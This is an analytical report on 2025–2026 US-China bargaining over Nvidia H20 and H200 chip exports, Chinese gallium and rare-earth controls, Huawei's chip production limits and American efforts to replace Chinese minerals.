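A week after this exchange, BIS issued its rule on remote access. *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the truce rested on an unwritten bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing. By that account, the United States broke its side of the bargain by issuing the rule.

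MOFCOM replied on 17 November that the rule deviated from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures, going further than its protest in June, after BIS moved to close another gap in the chip controls. In November it also asked for talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*).

In December 2024, MOFCOM banned mineral exports to the US one day after new US chip controls. This time it could have let the same ban return on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January. On about the same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which partly fulfilled a pledge from the May summit.

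Chinese experts close to the government describe the extension as restraint. Zhou Mi of MOFCOM's research institute called it "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*. Some of China's other behavior supports this view. Xu (2026) reports in *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* that China had condemned new American tariffs in July without retaliating. Xi Jinping also has reasons at home to want calm before a party congress in 2027. The day after Washington announced its planned 20% tariff, MOFCOM's spokesman said that extending the truce again would serve both countries, according to 黄 and 谢 (2026) in *商务部：坚决反对美对中国等经济体加征301关税*.

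But the tariff barely tests China's patience. It would restore a level that Beijing itself has called consistent with the truce, according to Bloomberg's *China dismisses US tariff prospect as ‘political manoeuvring’*. Greer said the Chinese understood there would be "some level of tariffs".

The extension may also have had little to do with the chip rule. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that China had probably already planned it. He thought Beijing might have announced it a few days early to send Trump a message, because Trump had just helped Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, return as Nvidia's chief executive. There is no evidence that the two events were connected.

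Beijing seems more likely to be holding its threat in reserve. MOFCOM renewed the suspension for only two months, after previously granting a year. Zhao Minghao's remark about a "re-escalation switch" describes this fairly well. The damage from the American rule will depend on how strictly BIS applies it, which Beijing doesn't know yet. Restoring the ban in November would have used up a threat that China may need more in February. It would also have risked the tariff relief and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which together are probably worth more to China than hurting American gallium buyers.

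Fear of speeding up American substitution is the hardest motive to support. Washington has set aside billions of dollars to secure minerals outside China, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce*, and Trump claimed in November that the United States would "catch" China in rare earths within ten months. But a government seriously worried about new competitors wouldn't let yttrium sell abroad for 125 times its price at home. Chinese officials may take more care over gallium, which they could cut off completely, than over metals they can ration, though none has said so publicly.

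Yttrium is also evidence against the idea that China is acting simply out of goodwill. If China mainly wanted to reassure Washington, the easiest gesture would be to approve more licences under the April 2025 system, which would need no announcement and would address American officials' most frequent complaint.

China's robot export controls of 30 November may have been retaliation by other means. They came two weeks after the chip rule and five days after the American tariff plan, so the timing doesn't show which of the two, if either, China was responding to.

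The United States issued the remote-access rule despite China's control of minerals. American officials knew that the gallium suspension would expire 11 days later. Either they expected Beijing to extend it, or they thought that closing the gap in the chip controls was worth another shortage. In October 2025 China was threatening new and much wider controls, and Washington could not be sure how far Beijing would go. By November 2026 a year of extensions may have made the threat look less serious.

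MOFCOM must make its next decision on gallium by 27 January, three weeks before the deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies to get their American licences. Unless BIS decides the important cases early, Beijing will not yet know how much computing power its companies will lose, so it will have a good reason to extend the suspension for another short period.

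## Why did Washington reopen sales of H20 and H200 chips?

The Busan truce left the American chip rules in place, but Washington relaxed its limits on two Nvidia chips around the same time. In July 2025 it reopened sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April. In December it said China could also buy the much faster H200. American officials have given several reasons for these decisions, some of which conflict. Beijing has let in only a small part of what Washington approved.

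### From the H20 ban to the H200 rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the same limits applied to AMD's MI308.

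The administration reversed this decision in mid-July. It then began issuing licences, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales, according to iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy*. At the end of August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Washington had not published a regulation codifying the arrangement, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

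On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. BIS issued a rule allowing these sales, which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule does not include the 25%, which the government collects through a tariff instead. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the chips in Taiwan and sends them to the United States for testing. They incur a 25% import duty there before going on to China, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips take this route.

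The January rule moved a chip to case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits seem designed to fit two existing products, since AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just qualifies.

### How large each step was

The H20 and H200 differ much more in computing power than in memory. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the older H100 at up to 6.69 times the speed of the H20. The H100 and H200 have the same total processing performance (TPP), so the H20's must be about 2,370. The memory figures below come from Nvidia's product specifications.

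| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed | Status for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second | Licences available since July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 180–192 GB | 8 TB per second | Presumption of denial |

Computing power matters most in training. When a model answers a user, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it responds. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's computing power but 83% of its memory speed, so it is poor for training but good for running finished models. Reopening H20 sales therefore mainly helped Chinese companies serve customers, while the H200 decision offered them a chip that could train advanced models. The B200 has more than twice the H200's computing power.

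Lifting the three-month-old H20 ban returned Chinese buyers to the position they were in in March 2025, while the H200 decision gave them more access than they had had at any time since the October 2023 rule.

### A trade for rare earths

The H20 decision came a few weeks after the London talks, in which China promised to approve more rare-earth exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters on 15 July 2025 that the H20 was part of the trade deal over magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg Television the same day that the US had used the H20 controls as leverage in Geneva and London.

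These statements are fairly good evidence of cause by the tests set out earlier, because a government that had cited a supercomputer risk in April had little reason to advertise that it had traded the restriction away. No official announced that the risk had gone. By Bessent's account, Washington may even have imposed the ban partly to have something to give back. But both men had a deal to promote, and a chip sale looks better at home if it was made in exchange for magnets than if it was a favour to Nvidia.

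China's behaviour fits the explanation less well. Within weeks its regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. A government that had bargained hard for the chip would presumably have let its companies use it. Beijing may have wanted Washington to loosen an export control more than it wanted the chips, but the Chinese accounts of the London deal don't mention the H20.

There is less evidence of an exchange for the H200. Trump had said he might discuss Blackwell chips with Xi in Busan, but afterwards said they did not come up, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. He announced the H200 decision more than five weeks later, after both sides had suspended their autumn controls. No one has identified a matching move by China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, describes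 the licensing arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing but doesn't say what Beijing gave in return. Trump said only that Xi had responded positively.

Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Meeks opposes the policy, so his description adds little to what cabinet members themselves said about the H20. The truce probably made it easier to reopen H200 sales, but the sales probably weren't part of the deal.

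### Nvidia's lobbying and the money

Nvidia expected the H20 ban to result in a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and recorded $4.5 billion. The ban also stopped $2.5 billion of sales in that quarter, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected it to cost about $8 billion in the next, according to NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the $50 billion Chinese market was now effectively closed to American companies.

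Huang spent much of 2025 travelling between Washington and Beijing. Observer credits him with persuading Trump to lift the H20 ban, and the Reuters report in Republic World says the January 2026 rule followed months of his lobbying. Trump justified the H200 decision largely on commercial grounds, saying it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

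The government's share of the sales was never likely to be large compared with the federal budget. In August 2025 Kress thought H20 sales might reach $2 billion to $5 billion that quarter if restrictions eased, and the government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. Bloomberg Intelligence later estimated that the H200 could bring in $10 billion a year in China, a 25% share of which would be about $2.5 billion. But the money gave Trump an answer to critics who said he was helping a rival for nothing.

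The timing of Nvidia's lobbying is weak evidence that it influenced the decision, because lobbying that continues for months will precede almost any decision. Nvidia's unsuccessful requests are better evidence. Under Huang, the company also sought permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, and the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. Access to the president was therefore not enough, and Nvidia succeeded with the chips that officials could describe as old or weak.

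Nvidia didn't get everything it wanted on the H200 either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved only 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a House committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

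### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

On the day he linked the H20 to magnets, Lutnick also gave CNBC a different reason. He said the aim was to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". A technology stack is the chips and software on which developers build their products. The most important part of Nvidia's is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their code on its chips. A company with years of CUDA code must adapt and test much of it before moving to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

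David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, made a commercial argument for the sales. He said in December 2025 that selling "lagging" chips could take market share from Huawei, according to Asianet Newsable's *White House AI Czar Sounds Alarm On Nvidia*. Huawei would then have less revenue and fewer developers improving its software. Kessler made a milder commercial argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

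The argument has some merit as a bargaining strategy because, by Hirschman's reasoning, selling chips now could make a later cut-off more painful. But the customer has to be willing to become dependent, and Washington had shown in April 2025 that it could stop sales without warning. Lutnick then announced the plan on television, in a remark that some Chinese leaders found insulting. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, when Britain forced China to legalise the drug.

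Lutnick and other officials also defended the H20 decision by saying that Chinese companies could already get chips that were at least as good, according to Shorouk News (2025). If that was true, the sales would do little harm, but they would also do less to keep Chinese developers away from Huawei. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, disagreed. He wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese manufacturers could produce, particularly in memory. He argued that officials should compare it with the best chip China could make in quantity, because almost any chip would look harmless compared with Nvidia's best.

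The same dispute arose over the H200. Press reports said Trump had approved the sales partly because of Huawei's progress. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports Moolenaar's reply that Huawei had made those gains with parts it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse. If he was right, Washington relaxed the earlier controls just as they were starting to work.

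Officials have also disagreed about how good a chip to sell. In July 2025 Lutnick said Washington had settled on Nvidia's "fourth best". Five months later Trump approved the H200, which Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) called the company's second-most powerful chip. Democrats in Congress pointed out that the Justice Department had recently described H200 chips as "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*.

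In November 2026 Bessent was still inconsistent about which Nvidia chips Trump would let China buy. On the 13th he said Trump had made it very clear that China should get none "above H100s", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out the H200, which the Commerce Department had been licensing for months. A week later he put Trump's "very firm line" at the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*. He may have misspoken the first time.

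The January rule doesn't look like an attempt to create dependence. Exporters must show that sales to China won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. A company trying to win over developers would normally make its product plentiful, but BIS approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips sought for Alibaba, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Some officials, including Sacks, probably believed the argument for dependence, but others in the administration wrote conditions that worked against it.

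Of the three explanations, the trade for rare earths is the best supported for reopening H20 sales, because two of the officials involved cited it. Lobbying and the dependence argument better explain the H200 decision. These two are hard to separate because Nvidia supplied much of the dependence argument itself. Huang had been telling officials for months that American technology should become the global standard.

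### Beijing holds the chips back

After Lutnick's interview, China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry looked for ways to steer companies away from the H20. State media called the chip unsafe and outdated. The government had also told domestic data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from Chinese manufacturers. By late August Nvidia had stopped making the H20, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that 700,000 chips intended for China were sitting idle. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

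Beijing was slower to decide on the H200. Officials held emergency meetings in December 2025 and considered making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. They also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and how they would use them. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said "they're rejecting our chips", though he was relying on news articles. Nvidia had told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, but it had delivered none by May.

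Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. That month Chinese officials told some large companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should run their models on Chinese processors where possible.

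Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose slightly, to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the figure covers the whole Hopper series, which includes the H200.

Most of the chips did not get past the border, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA in early November. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports.

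| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | more than 3.4 million |
| BIS had approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported overall limit, July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure may be too high. Even at $20,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth $12 billion, five times the Chinese Hopper sales Nvidia recorded for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sold or the two sources overestimated the number. If the sources were right, nearly all the chips must have reached Hong Kong after Kessler's testimony in July.

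On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, though he has since returned, and BIS had issued its remote-access rule the previous day. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* quoted an analyst who thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. Bessent blamed weak Chinese demand.

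### Why were orders so low?

Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China building its own chips. But by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in China, about three times as much as a year earlier. If Chinese companies had good alternatives, the price should have fallen with demand. Bessent also said that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, which makes it harder to believe that Chinese buyers had lost interest in Nvidia.

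The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The orders suggest that the companies still want Nvidia's software, even on weaker hardware, though they may also have been stocking up before the next restriction.

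The licence terms could explain some of the reluctance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a buyer that rents out computing power must disclose its remote users in China and several other countries. It also needs permission to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. Read literally, this could stop a cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Alibaba does with many of its models. The American government would also learn a good deal about the buyer's business.

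The terms didn't stop Nvidia and AMD from applying to sell 3.4 million chips, presumably with customers in mind. Some of those customers may have asked for more than they needed, expecting Washington to cut the number. But Tencent got permission for all 150,000 it asked for. If it was one of the companies that had received about 10,000 by November, something other than Washington's limit held it back.

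Political instruction therefore explains most of the shortfall. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Beijing could keep H200s out partly because companies rented newer Nvidia chips abroad and Chinese factories met some of the remaining demand. BIS's remote-access rule makes renting harder. If Beijing now releases the chips in Hong Kong, that will suggest it could refuse them only while companies could rent.

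### Is a declined offer a concession?

The January rule is a concession as defined here, whether or not China then bought the chips, because Beijing had objected to American chip controls for years and Washington loosened one. Trump also accepted criticism from both parties in Congress for the rule. Offering it would have been much harder for him if the political damage at home had depended on the number of chips delivered.

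An H200 licence has some value to Beijing even if nobody uses it yet, because it gives China a reserve supply of chips in case its own factories fall behind. Beijing has already used a little of that supply for training. But there is no sign that Washington got anything in return.

By refusing the chips, Beijing may also have been trying to improve its bargaining position. If American officials conclude that China doesn't need the H200, they may offer something better or stop thinking of chips as a source of leverage. Within days, Sacks had more or less concluded that China didn't need it. The price of H200 servers suggests he was too quick to do so, at least about what Chinese companies wanted.

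### The Blackwell offer

During the Shenzhen summit, Trump raised the prospect of letting Nvidia sell China a better chip. He told Fox News that "in two years or three years" he would say, "go ahead. You can now sell Blackwells". He described the chips already approved for China as "semi-obsolete" and said Nvidia hadn't sold many of them.

Trump's remark was less generous than what Bessent had suggested a year earlier. In November 2025 Bessent called Blackwell the "crown jewel" but thought Nvidia might be able to sell it to China once newer chips overtook it, in perhaps 12 or 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. That would have put the start of sales between November 2026 and November 2027, whereas Trump's remark puts it between November 2028 and November 2029.

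Chinese buyers would probably want Blackwell chips more than H200s. The unofficial price of a Blackwell server in China was above 20 million yuan in October, more than three times the price of an H200 server. But neither man tied the chips to anything China would have to do, so the remark gives Beijing no reason to make concessions now. Trump's term ends in January 2029, only two months after the earliest date he mentioned, and his successor would decide on any sale after that.

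## How quickly can each side replace what the other supplies?

How long either government keeps its leverage depends on how soon the other can replace what it now imports. Huawei plans to release its Ascend 970 in the last quarter of 2028, around the earliest time Trump mentioned for Blackwell sales. Epoch AI expects it to be the first Huawei chip to come close to the peak performance of the B200, a Blackwell chip. If Huawei can make it in quantity, China will hardly need Blackwell chips by the time Washington offers them. The United States is meanwhile paying for mines and magnet factories so that it can buy less from China.

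### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures most of them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The type of memory in each chip shows how much of this output still depends on foreign parts.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
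|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore use foreign memory, although Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The chip total matches a Wall Street Journal report summarised in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. McGuire's median forecast a year ago, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, was lower, at one million.

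Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, which will be far more powerful on average than Huawei's. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the share would still be only 6%. Feith, of the Hudson Institute think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1–2%.

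Signs of shortage inside China are a better guide than these percentages to how badly China needs American chips, because Nvidia supplies most of the world while Huawei mainly supplies China. The price of Huawei's 950PR has risen by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

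Huawei's own data centre in the same region has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The largest American data centre has about 14 times as much.

### Memory and machines

High-bandwidth memory is China's tightest bottleneck in making AI chips. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it before the American export controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smugglers and Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, which is only beginning to make the memory in volume. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

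The share stays that low even though Chinese memory production should grow very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a total computing gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer chips will pair each gigabyte with about 9 times as much computing power as Huawei's, leaving a total gap of about 100 times.

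The second bottleneck is lithography. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. It uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the Taiwanese process that Nvidia is using for its next chips.

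A manufacturer can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies that work is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, only 12% would work at 800 square millimetres.

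Huawei's 2025 chip used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 950 chip uses two of about 400. At the same defect density, the share of working dies would rise from 18% to 35%. SMIC's real defect rate isn't public, but the calculation shows why Huawei might accept a smaller die to get more chips.

China has very ambitious targets for expanding advanced chip production. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, gives a goal of 100,000 advanced wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) within one or two years, up from fewer than 20,000. The Wall Street Journal reported a goal of more than 500,000 a month by 2030 and put last year's output at about 30,000. That is half again as high as TrendForce's starting figure, so even current output is uncertain. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip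 output* adds that foreign machines still far outperform Chinese ones.

More Chinese factories could still change the bargaining. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, in a scenario that is optimistic about Chinese memory production. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than the 8.8 million that the Institute for Progress expects China to have from all sources at the end of 2027. China could stop needing American chips around 2030 if Beijing wants only enough computing power to run AI services across its economy, but will need them for longer if it wants to match American developers.

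### The software cost of leaving Nvidia

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is years less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

Replacing Nvidia chips has proved easier for running finished models than for training them. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software, and that Alibaba and Tencent offered it to their cloud customers within hours. Training still depends largely on Nvidia. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman, lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek among the developers that rely primarily on Nvidia chips.

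Switching to Huawei's chips should get easier as more companies do it, because each large customer finds faults in Huawei's CANN software that Huawei can fix for the next one. Huawei has also given the 950 hardware support for the way programs written for Nvidia's CUDA organise their work, which should make those programs easier to adapt. Companies might still prefer to let others switch first, but Beijing is pressing them not to wait. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor, according to UDN's summary of the Wall Street Journal report.

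### How many years behind?

Bessent's claim that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind is hard to check because he didn't say what he was comparing. In *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind*, Jacobs reports a much smaller estimate from David Sacks. The estimates are easier to understand alongside what each one covers.

| Who | Gap | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, June 2025 | 1.5 to 2 years | Chip design |
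| Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, 2026 | 2 years | Chinese AI chips in general |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 3 to 4 years | Performance of the best chips |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Many years | Not defined |
| Analysts in the Wall Street Journal, 2026 | 10 to 50 years | Making EUV machines |

A country can be two years behind in design and ten or more behind in the machines needed to make what it designs. Liang said production capacity was the only real problem and would remain so through 2028.

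Most of these people also have something to gain from their numbers. Sacks was arguing that strict controls could backfire, Liang was answering investors, and Bessent was defending the administration's limits as sufficient. Jensen Huang, who wants permission to sell in China, has said China is "right behind us". Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful because Epoch publishes its model and inputs, though the estimate relies on Huawei's and Nvidia's own plans for chips that don't exist yet.

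### The gap between the models

China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, lag by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. According to CBS News, Trump told reporters in September that the United States led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years.

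The open-model figure only approximates China's position. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Chinese companies keep some models closed and American companies release some openly. The cyber figure covers a narrow set of skills, and a model may be better or worse at these than at other tasks. Trump did not name a test, and he may have been thinking of chips and data centres as well as models. His figure could also include finished but unreleased American models, which outsiders can't measure.

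A lag in months also doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese model is. If models improve twice as fast, a four-month lag means twice the difference in ability.

A four-month lag in open models means that Chinese companies can offer customers something nearly current, so Beijing has little commercial reason to make concessions for better chips. The lag in cyber capabilities matters more to its security services. A lag of four to seven months would leave China temporarily exposed to new American hacking tools, but negotiating a concession on minerals and seeing results from it might take longer than that. Only a lag of a year or more, especially a growing one, would give Beijing a strong reason to make concessions for access to computing power.

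Some of this closeness may depend on access to American models. In September, US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from American frontier models since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. If the accusation is right and American developers can stop the extraction, the lag could grow without any new chip rule.

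A company with a good model also needs chips to serve its users. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower Chinese prices probably explain part of the difference, but a chip shortage also limits how many customers a company can serve.

### Can the United States catch up in ten months?

On 17 November, in Manila, Trump said of China's rare-earth production, "We're going to catch them within 10 months, they say," which would mean by mid-September 2027. Berliner Zeitung's *Seltene Erden* compares the claim with US Geological Survey figures for 2025, when China mined about 270,000 tonnes and the United States 51,000. To match that Chinese output, American mines would have to produce more than five times as much. Catching up in refining and magnet-making, where China's share is above 90%,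 would take longer still.

Trump also claimed, more modestly, that "everything we need, we will have within 10 months", as quoted in Fakti's *Donald Trump*. This is less far-fetched because the United States needs much less than China, which makes magnets for the whole world. He did not say how much the country needs or whether he was counting supplies from allies.

The best-known American project will miss his deadline. In July 2025 MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, announced a deal with the Defense Department to build a second magnet factory. The company planned to start it up in 2028 and bring the combined capacity of its two factories to 10,000 tonnes a year. American buyers imported about 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year from China in 2022–24, so the two factories could in theory replace those shipments. They would not replace the Chinese magnets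 inside imported motors and electronics, or solve the yttrium shortage.

The deal includes a price floor, which may matter as much as the factory. The department guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient of strong magnets. If the market price falls to $70, the government pays the other $40. Without such a guarantee, Chinese producers could cut their prices when a competitor opened and raise them again after it closed, and investors who expected this wouldn't fund the factory.

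Stockpiles work sooner. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a minerals reserve with about $12 billion of public and private money. Once full, a reserve makes a deadlock easier for Washington to bear, but only until the minerals run out. Filling it is difficult when MOFCOM licenses so little of the scarcest metals for export.

Allied supply depends on commitments that are still mostly financial. The Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) said in May that it would mobilise $20 billion in public and private money for critical minerals, according to Gulf News' *Quad’s big critical minerals push*. Its leaders announced more agreements in Manila, but their joint statement did not specify quantities or investments.

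Malaysia has promised not to ban or limit mineral exports to the United States. It has an estimated 16.1 million tonnes of rare-earth deposits but lacks the technology to mine and process them, according to Asia Financial's *Trump Taps Southeast Asia For Rare Earths Amid China Uncertainty*. It has also discussed a processing project with China, which could leave American buyers of Malaysian rare earths dependent on Chinese technology.

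Japan's experience suggests that ten months is far too short to replace Chinese supplies. China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, and Tokyo then helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer with a refinery in Malaysia. Yet Gulf News reports that Japan was hit again when China recently halted shipments of some minerals after a diplomatic dispute.

### How using leverage wears it out

A cut-off makes substitutes more valuable to anyone who fears it will happen again. Suppose a motor manufacturer would pay an extra $5 million a year to buy magnets outside China, and would lose $50 million in a year when China cut it off. The more expensive magnets are worth buying only if the chance of a cut-off is above 10% a year. Before April 2025 the company might have put that chance at 2%. After weeks without magnets it might put it at 20%, and would then sign a long-term contract with a supplier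 outside China.

Once the new supplier has built its factory and the manufacturer is bound by a contract, MOFCOM may not get the customer back by lifting its restrictions. China has then lost some leverage even if it never refuses another licence. Threatening restrictions without imposing them has a similar but weaker effect, because it also makes buyers reconsider the risk of relying on Chinese supply.

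American chip controls have helped Huawei. Its AI chip revenue should reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's sales in China have collapsed. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of manufacturing tools and set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. But the controls are not the only cause of Huawei's growth. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, and since the summer of 2025 it has kept out many Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. McGuire thinks its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

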